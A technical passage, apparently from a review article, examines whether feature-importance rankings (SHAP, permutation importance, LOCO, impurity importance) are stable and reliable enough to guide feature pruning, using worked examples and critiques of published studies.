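where $h_s$ is the contribution of tree *s*. At each split, the algorithm picks the feature that reduces the error most. If floor area and the number of rooms carry nearly the same information, tiny differences in the rows a tree happens to see decide which of them wins.

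Suppose the model uses floor area for the first split. That split captures part of the signal the two features share, and later trees fit what is left. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that floor area then keeps a slight advantage in the residuals, which adds up over hundreds of trees to a much higher importance score. With another seed, the model might use the number of rooms first and give it the high score instead, while the predictions barely change.

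The most direct test used five equally important features that correlated at 0.9, so a fair score would give each of them 20 per cent of the group's total. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share grew steadily with the number of trees. Averaging the scores of independently trained models with the same total number of trees kept the share flat. In another comparison, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least repeatable rankings of any method tested.

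These results are consistent with first-mover bias, but they could also have other explanations. Averaging independent models evens out any random imbalance, whatever its cause, and the later trees in a long sequence may be fitting noise. It is also not obvious in theory that the feature used first should keep its advantage. In a linear version of boosting with two equally important features, a small first step on floor area leaves residuals that correlate slightly more with the number of rooms, so the next step favours that feature. Caraker and colleagues present first-mover bias as only one of the contributors to unstable rankings.

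The same three researchers predict the size of the gap in a longer paper. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Once the model knows the winning feature, the other has only 1 − ρ² of its variance left to contribute. They assume that the two features share the *T* trees of a model in proportion to 1 and 1 − ρ²:

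$$n_{\text{first}}=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_{\text{other}}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad \frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the winner would get 84 splits and the other feature 16. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the winner's score would be 5.3 times the other's.

One simulation measured the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models of 100 trees. The simulated data had 2,000 rows and two groups of five correlated features, and each setting used 30 seeds.

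| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At high correlations the measured ratios are far below the prediction, partly because one split on a normally distributed feature captures only 2/π of its variance, about 64 per cent. The feature chosen for the split therefore can't capture all of the shared signal at once. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² lowers the prediction at a correlation of 0.9 to about 2.1, close to the 1.99 measured for trees with a single split.

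Even with the correction, the formula is inaccurate for deeper trees. At depth 10 the ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, where the features share little signal, so most of that gap must have another cause. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, and for trees of depth 3 at a correlation of 0.95 its prediction is nearly eight times too high.

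The size of this gap affects whether a feature is pruned. A feature with a fifth of the winner's score could drop from near the top of the list to below the cut-off, while one with three quarters of the winner's score would usually fall only a few places.

### Random forests, the lasso and neural networks

A random forest trains each tree independently, so a split in one tree doesn't affect the others. When the choice for a split is between two equally useful features, each is chosen about half the time. Out of 100 such splits, each feature would typically be chosen for between 45 and 55, and out of 10,000, for between 4,950 and 5,050. The ratio of their scores therefore approaches 1 as more trees are added.

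Features with nearly equal scores can still swap places when a forest is retrained with a different seed. Larger forests average out more of the seed's influence, so eventually the feature with the slightly higher score in that particular sample consistently ranks higher. This fits Oh's finding that larger forests made selection more stable. However, adding trees doesn't stop the ranking from depending on the sample.

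The *lasso* is a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Of two highly correlated features, it often keeps one and drops the other. Small differences in a finite sample lead it to favour one, but with unlimited data it would give equal coefficients to two features that have equal effects and are not perfect copies. Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the ratio between the two features' scores as infinite at any positive correlation. The lasso normally has a single solution for a given dataset and penalty, so training it again on the same rows gives the same ranking, though training it on a new sample may not.

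Neural networks start from random weights, so training the same model again can change how much it relies on each correlated input, and so change the ranking. The size of the change depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and there is no general formula for it.

### A theorem about collinear features

Caraker and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, no ranking can have three desirable properties at once. Let φⱼ(*f*) be the importance of feature *j* in model *f*.

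- A ranking is *faithful* to model *f* if it puts *j* above *k* whenever φⱼ(*f*) > φₖ(*f*).
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The condition is that for two collinear features *j* and *k*, two models *f* and *f′* exist that rank them in opposite orders, so that φⱼ(*f*) > φₖ(*f*) but φₖ(*f′*) > φⱼ(*f′*). In practice, the relevant models are those that predict about equally well.

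The proof is short. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the features first, say *j*. Because it is stable, it also puts *j* first for model *f′*. But *k* has the higher score in *f′*, so a faithful ranking must put *k* first, which is a contradiction. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The theorem shows only that one fixed list can't match two models that rank two features differently. It doesn't predict how often retraining will produce such models. To predict that, Caraker and colleagues also assume symmetry, meaning that both features relate to the outcome in the same way and the training algorithm treats all columns alike. Each order of the two features then has a probability of one half.

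Real features are rarely that symmetric. If the gap between two scores has mean μ and standard deviation σ across training runs, and is roughly normally distributed, the less common order appears with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap as large as its own standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16 per cent, and one twice as large gives 2 per cent. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula matched the observed rates well when the ratio was above 0.5. Below that it predicted an average of 40 per cent, while the observed average was 18.

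It is less clear how different two features must be before their order stays the same across training runs. In simulations with known effects, two features had effects of 1.1 and 0.9, and their order did not flip when the correlation was 0.5 or 0.7. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper reports a flip rate of 48 per cent for this difference in one experiment and zero in another.

Pruning also doesn't need a complete ranking, only a division into features to keep and features to delete, so the conflict in the theorem affects pruning only when the cut-off falls between the two collinear features. Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness by averaging scores over many models and reporting indistinguishable features as tied.

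### Flip rates in the breast-cancer data

Their most detailed experiments use a public dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, or 435 pairs of features. Many of the measurements overlap heavily, since the radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus all describe its size. In the main experiment, they trained 50 XGBoost models of 100 trees each and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP.

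The flip rate for a pair of features here is the share of models in which the two appear in the less common order, so it is at most 50 per cent. A pair counts as unstable if its flip rate exceeds 10 per cent, which means at least 6 of the 50 models have the less common order.

| What changed between runs | Importance method | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, with a new train/test split each time | SHAP | 162 (37%) |
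| XGBoost, with a fixed split | SHAP | 102 (23%) |
| XGBoost, in a comparison of methods | SHAP | 180 (41%) |
| XGBoost, in a comparison of methods | Permutation importance | 396 (91%) |
| Neural network | KernelSHAP | 380 (87%) |
| Only the background rows (50), same network | KernelSHAP | 47 (11%) |
| Only the background rows (200), same network | KernelSHAP | 18 (4%) |

One of the least stable pairs was the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, which correlate at 0.98 and had a flip rate of 48 per cent. High correlation alone did not make a pair unstable. Mean area correlates at 0.82 with a measure of how indented the nuclei are, but the two differed clearly in importance, and their flip rate was only 2 per cent.

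The figure of 37 per cent overstates the effect of retraining because each of those models had its own train/test split. The training rows and the rows used to compute the SHAP averages therefore changed along with the seed. When the split was fixed and each tree used a random 80 per cent of the training rows, the figure fell to 23 per cent.

The true difference may be larger. The fixed-split experiment reports a maximum flip rate of 0.51, but the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* cannot exceed 0.5. The reported maximum does match the share of model pairs that disagree when 50 models split evenly. By that measure, three dissenting models out of 50 put the flip rate above 10 per cent, so the 23 per cent figure probably comes from a looser test than the 37 per cent figure.

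In another comparison, Caraker and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time. When only XGBoost's internal row sampling changed, they found 67 unstable pairs and an average Kendall correlation of 0.39 between rankings. When the seed stayed fixed but each model trained on a different 80 per cent of the rows, they found 45 unstable pairs and an average correlation of 0.46. Like Oh's results, these suggest that the seed can matter at least as much as a moderate change in the sample.

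Permutation importance was far less stable than SHAP in these data. Caraker and colleagues suggest that SHAP's averaging over many coalitions reduces its variance, while shuffling adds noise to permutation importance. They also note that 97 per cent of the pairs unstable under SHAP were unstable under permutation importance, and take this as a sign that collinearity drives the instability in both methods. But a high overlap was almost inevitable, because 91 per cent of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence of a common cause.

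For neural networks, some of the instability could have come from KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and background rows to compute importance scores. To measure this, the researchers kept one network fixed and computed its scores 20 times with different background rows. They found that 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, compared with 87 per cent across 20 separately trained networks. The average flip rate was 3 per cent for the fixed network and 28 per cent for the retrained ones. Most of the changes therefore came from retraining the networks.

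### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues next tested 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard machine-learning benchmark. For each dataset they trained 20 small XGBoost models with different seeds, fitting each tree to 80 per cent of the rows and columns. They then compared the SHAP scores of features that correlated above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68 per cent), at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent.

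A dataset counts as unstable in the survey if it has even one such pair, so the result depends heavily on the number of features. The share of unstable datasets was 35 per cent among those with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among those with 20 or more. A table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so finding one that flips is not surprising.

The researchers call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses an unstable pair. If one order truly appears in 10 per cent of training runs, the chance of seeing it in at least three of the 20 models, as the threshold requires, is only 32 per cent. But the survey could also overstate the share of unstable datasets. A pair with a true rate of 5 per cent passes the threshold 7.5 per cent of the time, so a dataset with nine independent pairs of this kind would have about an even chance of counting as unstable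 by luck.

The survey also does not record whether flips crossed a pruning cut-off, so the 68 per cent figure does not estimate how often pruning decisions are unstable.

### Rankings that barely change

A dataset of 32,581 loans from the lending platform Lending Club had no unstable pairs. Only three pairs of features correlated at 0.5 or more, and in each pair one feature was clearly more important. For example, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history correlated at 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. California Housing, a dataset with eight features, had one unstable pair out of 28.

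Retraining with a different seed can also leave the rankings unchanged. XGBoost's training is deterministic when it uses every row and column for each tree, and all 50 models in Caraker and colleagues' test of this setting had identical rankings. XGBoost uses every row and column by default, although the paper gives the default row share as 0.8 instead of 1. A practitioner who changes only the seed may therefore train the same model repeatedly and conclude that its ranking is stable. The ranking could still change with the sample, as the test with different training rows showed.

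In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP rankings were highly stable when models were retrained with different random seeds. They used 5,396 matches from five leading European leagues to predict goal difference from 17 event counts, such as shots on target and successful passes. They trained each model with five seeds, and the average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

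With 17 features, a correlation of 0.990 corresponds to about four swaps between neighbours in the ranking. At 0.909, a typical feature shifts by about two places. That could change which features are kept if the list is cut near the middle.

The stability of the network's rankings also depended on which matches the researchers used to compute the scores. When Tsai and colleagues applied the same models to 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team, the forest's correlation stayed at 0.988, but the network's fell to 0.231, which corresponds to a typical shift of about six places. The networks' rankings were broadly similar for matches like those in the training data, but much less so for matches from a different level of play. The sample is very small and comes from one team, so the exact figure means little.

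### The Rashomon set

Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models that would fit the data well. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name *Rashomon effect* for the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a given class, such as linear models or small decision trees, whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

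$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici use this set to ask how much a good model could rely on a feature. They measure one model's reliance by permutation importance, taken as the ratio of the shuffled error to the ordinary error, so a value of 1 means no reliance. *Model class reliance* is the range of this value over the whole set:

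$$\text{MCR}_j=\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon}\text{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon}\text{MR}_j(f)\Bigr].$$

The heating example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose again that the random variation in the bills has a variance of 1, so the best linear model has a squared error of 1. A tolerance of 0.05 then allows models whose error is up to 5 per cent higher. Some of these models have coefficients of 0 for floor area and about 0.85 for the number of rooms, while others have 1 for floor area and almost 0 for the number of rooms.

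The permutation importance of floor area, measured as a difference instead of a ratio, is 0.50 in the best model but ranges from about 0 to 1.9. Its rank therefore ranges from last to second. The importance of outdoor temperature, which no other feature can replace, ranges only from about 1.5 to 2.5.

If a feature's range starts near zero, some good model does without that feature. But like LOCO, the range covers only one feature at a time. For example, the ranges for floor area and the number of rooms both start near zero, but no model within the tolerance does without both. The range also doesn't predict what will happen on retraining, because ordinary least squares would return the same coefficients every time, however many other good models exist.

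Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for most kinds of model, but small decision trees are an exception. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed a fast algorithm that lists these trees in order, starting with the best. They used trees with up to four levels of yes/no questions and scored each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty per leaf. To rank features, they removed one at a time, listed the best trees again and measured how much the scores worsened. They did this for the single best tree and for the best 10,000, on 20 bootstrap samples of each of 29 datasets.

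The two rankings often disagreed. Their Kendall correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank-marketing dataset, and it reached 0.7 on only 5 of the 29 datasets. The top five features were much more stable, and Arslan and colleagues report a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 for them on 19 datasets. These figures are probably the share of the five features that both rankings had in common, because two sets of five can share four features but can't have a Jaccard index of 0.8. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the number of datasets with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 from 5 to 17, and the number with a top-five overlap of at least 0.8 from 19 to 26.

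Some of these trees are only loosely "near-optimal". To collect 10,000 trees for the bank data, Arslan and colleagues had to accept scores up to 23 per cent worse than the best, while 5 per cent was enough for a tic-tac-toe dataset. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from trees that a practitioner would not choose.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. Removing a feature that the best tree does not use leaves that tree available, so the feature's score is exactly zero. A small tree uses few features, so many others tie at zero, and their order at the bottom of the list is arbitrary. The ranking from 10,000 trees separates these features because some of the other trees use them. The arbitrary order would not harm pruning as long as the practitioner deletes only features that the best tree does not use, since that tree would remain available even if all of them were removed together.

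## Do importance methods agree on which features to drop?

Two importance methods can rank features differently even when the data, seed and model are fixed. In the heating example, SHAP, permutation importance and LOCO all put the five features in the same order, but methods can disagree even on a model with only three features.

### Three scores for one linear model

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two standard normal features, x1 and x2, plus noise. The features have a correlation of 0.9, and a linear model has learned the correct coefficient of 1 for each.

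Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent draw x̃1, which shifts each prediction by x̃1 − x1. The noise is unrelated to this shift, so the squared error rises by

$$\text{PFI}_1=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde x_1-x_1)^2\bigr]=1+1=2.$$

LOCO retrains the model without x1. The best guess of x1 from x2 is 0.9 times x2, so the coefficient of x2 rises from 1 to 1.9. The model loses only the part of x1 that x2 can't predict:

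$$\text{LOCO}_1=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-0.9\,x_2)^2\bigr]=1-0.9^2=0.19.$$

With a coefficient of 1 and a mean of 0, the interventional SHAP value of x1 is x1 itself, so the global score is

$$\bar\phi_1=\mathbb{E}|x_1|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80.$$

The permutation importance of 2 and the SHAP score of 0.80 both show that this trained model uses x1. The LOCO score of 0.19 measures how much worse a retrained model would predict without it. x1 also carries a lot of information on its own, which none of the three scores measures. A model with x1 alone would remove 3.61 of the 3.8 units of squared error that the two features remove together.

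Only the order of the scores can be compared directly across methods. The table adds a third feature, x3, which is independent of the others and has a coefficient of 0.5.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | LOCO | Error removed by the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| x2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| x3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

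SHAP and permutation importance rank x3 last, while LOCO ranks it first.

The conflict comes from whether a method respects the correlation between features, not from retraining. Hooker and Mentch also consider a conditional version of permutation importance, which does not retrain the model but draws the new values of x1 from cases with similar values of the other features. They show that for linear models this score is about twice the LOCO score, so both methods rank features in the same order. In their simulations, the two methods also ranked features similarly for random forests and neural networks. *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for reconciling explanation methods, attributes such conflicts to correlations and interactions between features. It divides the data into regions where these are weak, and the methods then agree much better.

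Statisticians disagree about whether LOCO treats correlated features well. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, point out that an exact copy of another feature gets a LOCO score of zero, however strongly the outcome depends on it. They accept that zero is technically correct, since dropping the copy doesn't raise the error, but worry that readers will think the feature is irrelevant. In their examples, a Shapley score based on prediction error can instead be large for a feature with no effect of its own, merely because the feature duplicates others that do have one. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the share of the feature that the others can't predict. In the table, this would raise the score of x1 from 0.19 to 1 and leave x3 at 0.25. The adjusted scores are a better guide to the coefficients but a worse guide to pruning, because deleting x1 raises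 the error by only 0.19.

### Features with many possible splits

Some disagreements between methods come from bias in one of them rather than from differences in what they measure. Impurity importance, for example, favours features that give a tree many places to split, whether or not they help predict the outcome.

A tree tries every possible split on a feature and keeps the best one. A yes/no feature allows one split, while a feature with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with 20 allows more than 500,000. With so many splits to try, one is likely to fit the training rows well by chance, and impurity importance counts that fit as a real improvement.

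In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested impurity importance on 120 simulated cases with a binary outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the features was related to the outcome, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature mattered, and it changed the probability of the outcome from 30 to 70 per cent. Its average impurity score was barely higher than in the first simulation and did not distinguish it from the irrelevant features. Dropping the lowest-ranked features could therefore easily remove the only useful one.

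Permutation importance did better, scoring the useless features at about zero on average, though the scores of those with many categories varied widely from run to run. With the 30-to-70 difference, unscaled permutation importance from a standard random forest ranked the right feature first in 93 per cent of 1,000 runs. With a difference of 45 to 55 per cent, that fell to 19 per cent, no better than picking one of the five at random. Strobl and colleagues traced part of the problem to bootstrap sampling, which exaggerates chance associations. They recommended a forest that chooses splits by a significance test and samples without replacement. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a correction to impurity importance that is almost as fast to compute as the original score.

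SHAP can have the same bias. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Loecher trained a random forest to predict who survived the *Titanic*, using age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is an arbitrary label, yet it received a sizeable SHAP score. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023), Loecher shuffled the IDs in the same data and found that their SHAP values hardly changed, so the score did not come from a hidden pattern in the numbering.

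The 2023 paper also tested whether several scores could separate 5 useful features from 45 useless ones. The measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen useful feature scores higher than a randomly chosen useless one.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.66 |
| SHAP, using only rows a tree did not train on | 0.73 |
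| SHAP, with Loecher's correction | 0.89 |

An AUC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing, but the simulation was close to a worst case because Loecher always drew the useful features from the ten with the fewest possible values. The correction compares a feature's SHAP values on rows used to train the trees with its SHAP values on rows that were not. For a useless feature, these two sets of SHAP values are nearly unrelated, so the correction shrinks the feature's score towards zero.

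Deep trees make the bias in importance scores worse. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* gives an upper limit on the bias of impurity importance, and that limit rises as the minimum leaf size gets smaller. In the paper's simulations, SHAP's bias also grew with tree depth. Boosted models usually have shallower trees than random forests, so their importance scores may be less biased.

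### Shuffling correlated features

Shuffling correlated features creates unrealistic rows, such as the pregnant men described earlier, and these can distort permutation importance. A linear model extends the same straight line to these rows, so a feature's importance score still reflects its coefficient. A random forest or neural network has to *extrapolate*, or predict for cases unlike any it trained on, and those predictions can be almost arbitrary.

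Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling can make a feature with no effect appear important. In their example, the outcome depends only on x1, but x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The training points lie along a diagonal, and shuffling x2 scatters them over the whole square, including corners that had no training data. In those corners, each tree predicts an average of training points from one end of the diagonal or the other. Which end it uses can depend on x2, so shuffling x2 can change the prediction.

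They also simulated ten features with known coefficients, two of which correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Both kinds of model gave the correct order when the features were independent. Linear models gave the correct order with or without the correlation.

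Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values in the trained model, but low when they shuffled them and retrained the forest. Presumably the season and month supplied most of the same information. They note that selecting features by the first ranking might have kept temperature rather than the year, but they did not test how that choice would affect accuracy.

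Borgonovo and colleagues argue that SHAP has the same problem. *TRIP* (2025) offers a check for random forests. It adds a feature that is independent by construction, then tests whether shuffling a real feature sends rows further from where they started in the trees than shuffling the added one does. If it does, the real feature's permutation score may be unreliable.

*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that whether a correlated feature's high score counts as bias depends on the application. In genetics, for instance, a cluster of high-scoring correlated markers may help locate the variant responsible. In pruning, the same inflation keeps redundant features in the model.

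### Can the scores tell useful features from useless ones?

Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, tested XGBoost's built-in importance and SHAP on data where it was known which features mattered. The outcome depended on three of the six features, combined in a simple tree, and one of the three mattered much more than the other two. The figures below are each feature's share of the total importance, averaged over 2,000 runs with 5,000 rows each.

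| Feature | Built-in, low noise | SHAP, low noise | Built-in, high noise | SHAP, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature | 0.919 | 0.526 | 0.807 | 0.421 |
| Two weaker useful features | 0.019, 0.034 | 0.141, 0.136 | 0.044, 0.052 | 0.145, 0.115 |
| Three useless features | 0.008–0.011 | 0.065–0.066 | 0.027–0.036 | 0.106–0.107 |

Under high noise, the three useless features together received 32 per cent of the SHAP importance. The lowest score for a useful feature was 0.115 and the highest for a useless one was 0.107, so the order could easily reverse on a single dataset. Every useless feature had an average score well above zero, so a rule that deletes only features scoring zero would probably have kept them all.

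XGBoost's own importance score and SHAP both rank the useful features first on average, even under high noise, so Dunn and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for feature selection, with or without SHAP. They also judge SHAP against targets of 0.8 for the strongest feature and 0.1 for each of the other two useful features, which are approximately their shares of variance. A model that had learned the rule exactly would give mean absolute SHAP shares nearer 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so some of SHAP's apparent underestimate of the strongest feature comes from the choice of target. The target of zero for useless features is appropriate for any score.

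Single decision trees did much better, assigning almost no importance to the useless features. The best performer, Optimal Trees, comes from Interpretable AI, where all three researchers worked. The data also came from a single tree, which suits a method that fits single trees. In another experiment, the researchers gave some features only a few distinct values. This did not noticeably affect SHAP, though it did in Loecher's random forests. The difference is consistent with the idea that the bias depends on how the trees are grown.

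Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, compared permutation importance, SHAP and LIME on random forests. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the forest's output for similar cases and scores each feature by the size of its coefficient. On a simulated table with 40 features, the three methods each had a different feature that most often ranked first. On breast-cancer data, permutation importance favoured the radius of the largest nuclei, while SHAP and LIME favoured a measure of how indented the nuclei were. On a housing dataset, all three methods had the same top feature.

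Man and Chan repeated each method's random step up to 1,000 times and averaged the scores, but the ranks still varied between experiments on three of four datasets. In the simulated data, the variation persisted after they removed the redundant features. Near-ties are a likely reason, since those data also had 20 pure noise features whose true scores would all be close to zero. Differences in rank don't always change which features are selected. When Man and Chan kept the features with above-average scores in the simulated classification data, the SHAP and LIME selections gave identical results on three measures of accuracy, so the two methods had probably kept the same features.

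### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of such conflicts, though it covers explanations of single predictions, not global rankings. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction and 21 said the methods often disagreed.

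From the interviews they derived six measures. Four compare the top *k* features in two explanations:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* that both explanations include.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features that push the prediction in the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires both the same position and the same direction.

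The other two, Spearman's correlation and the share of pairs in the same order, apply to any chosen set of features.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but they measured it on each method's top five features, and any two sets of five from seven features share at least three. Random sets would score 0.71 on average. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, and more still for a model that classified news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But for images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of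 0.90.

In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When participants thought the two explanations did not match, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was on offer and Gradient × Input 7 per cent. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, and whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample is small. Picking the explanation that looks right is a poor test because it favours what the practitioner already believed.

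### Recent comparisons of global rankings

Work from 2025 and 2026 on global rankings finds more agreement than Krishna and colleagues did, especially between closely related methods. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits a model's output into contributions from features and their combinations. Its rankings had average Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with SHAP's on five datasets. With eight features, as in California Housing, a correlation of 0.93 means about three swaps between neighbouring features. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found strong agreement between two Shapley estimators and a method that removes one column at a time. A fourth method, which learns a mask over the columns, often gave a different order.

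Importance methods that share the Shapley formula can still select different features. *φ-Table* (2025) compared the top five features from six Shapley-based rankings of a neural network's features, including interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP and SAGE, and found that the sets could differ noticeably.

Importance methods often agree most at the top of the ranking. In *TraceSQL* (2026), a system that checks database queries written by a language model, five features ranked near the top under SHAP, permutation importance and the tree model's built-in score. But a feature that recorded whether a query used DISTINCT ranked first under permutation importance, fourth under SHAP and lower still under the built-in score. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) found that several methods broadly agreed on the leading features but ranked different members of each correlated group higher.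 Because of this disagreement, it kept all the features rather than pruning any.

These comparisons mostly cover the highest-ranked features. Someone who wants to delete the bottom half of a ranking needs to know whether the methods agree on that half, and high agreement on the top five features is weak evidence that they do.

### Why being right about different questions is not enough

People often reply that disagreement is harmless because each method correctly measures something different. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this position on many reported conflicts, noting that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. It advises first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and fill in missing values in the same way. A conflict suggests that something is wrong only if it remains after these checks.

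This is a sound defence of the methods as descriptions, since the scores of 2, 0.19 and 0.80 for x1 are all correct. Loecher makes a similar point about the *Titanic* forest. The trees did use the passenger ID, so its high SHAP score is accurate about the model, even though it is misleading about who survived.

Pruning is different because the practitioner has to delete a particular feature, and the methods disagree about which one is least important. In the three-feature example, SHAP and permutation importance rank x3 lowest, and deleting it raises the retrained model's error by 0.25. LOCO ranks x1 and x2 below x3, and deleting either one raises the error by only 0.19.

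LOCO gives the better ranking for deleting one feature but the worse one for deleting two. Its two lowest scores belong to x1 and x2, and deleting both raises the error by 3.8. Deleting the two features ranked lowest by SHAP or permutation importance, x3 and one of the correlated pair, raises it by only 0.44. As in the heating example, LOCO scores hold for only one deletion at a time. After x1 is deleted, the LOCO score of x2 rises from 0.19 to 3.61.

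Taking a vote among the methods doesn't solve this. Two of the three methods wrongly select x3 as the single feature to delete. Their agreement isn't independent evidence either, since in a linear model like this one both scores depend only on the size of the coefficient. In the *Titanic* forest, impurity importance and SHAP both gave the passenger ID a substantial score because they reflected the same overfitted trees.

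## Does a low score show that a feature can be removed?

A ranking can be the same for every sample, seed and method and still put a necessary feature at the bottom. Mean absolute SHAP came close to this in simulations by Wallsberger and colleagues, where it selected much the same features on each resample and the set was almost always wrong. Repeating the calculation can't reveal such an error. Whether a low score means the model can do without the feature depends on how the score treats impossible rows and overlapping features.

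### A feature with a SHAP value of zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the kind of feature that looks safest to prune, one whose SHAP value is exactly zero on every real row. They constructed a function of two features with data only on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, because its value can differ between points on the ring that have the same second feature. Yet the first feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero.

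The example relies on the artificial rows that interventional SHAP creates. Filling in a missing feature with values from the whole dataset often produces a point off the ring. The function's values there affect the SHAP values but no real prediction, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could choose them freely. They used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to keep the first feature's SHAP value at zero on the ring while making the predictions for two points with the same second feature differ as much as possible.

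A grid of nine cells shows the same effect and is small enough to check by hand. Suppose x1 and x2 can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\,(4x_2^2-1).$$

Only four of the nine combinations occur in the data, each equally often.

| (x1, x2) | In the data? | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
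| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | no | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | no | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the row (−1, 0), the average prediction is 0 before either feature is known. If x1 becomes known first, x2 still comes from the whole dataset, where it is 0 half the time. The average prediction becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so x1 contributes −1. If x2 becomes known first, the average prediction stays at 0, and x1 then moves it to 1, a contribution of +1. x1's two contributions average to zero.

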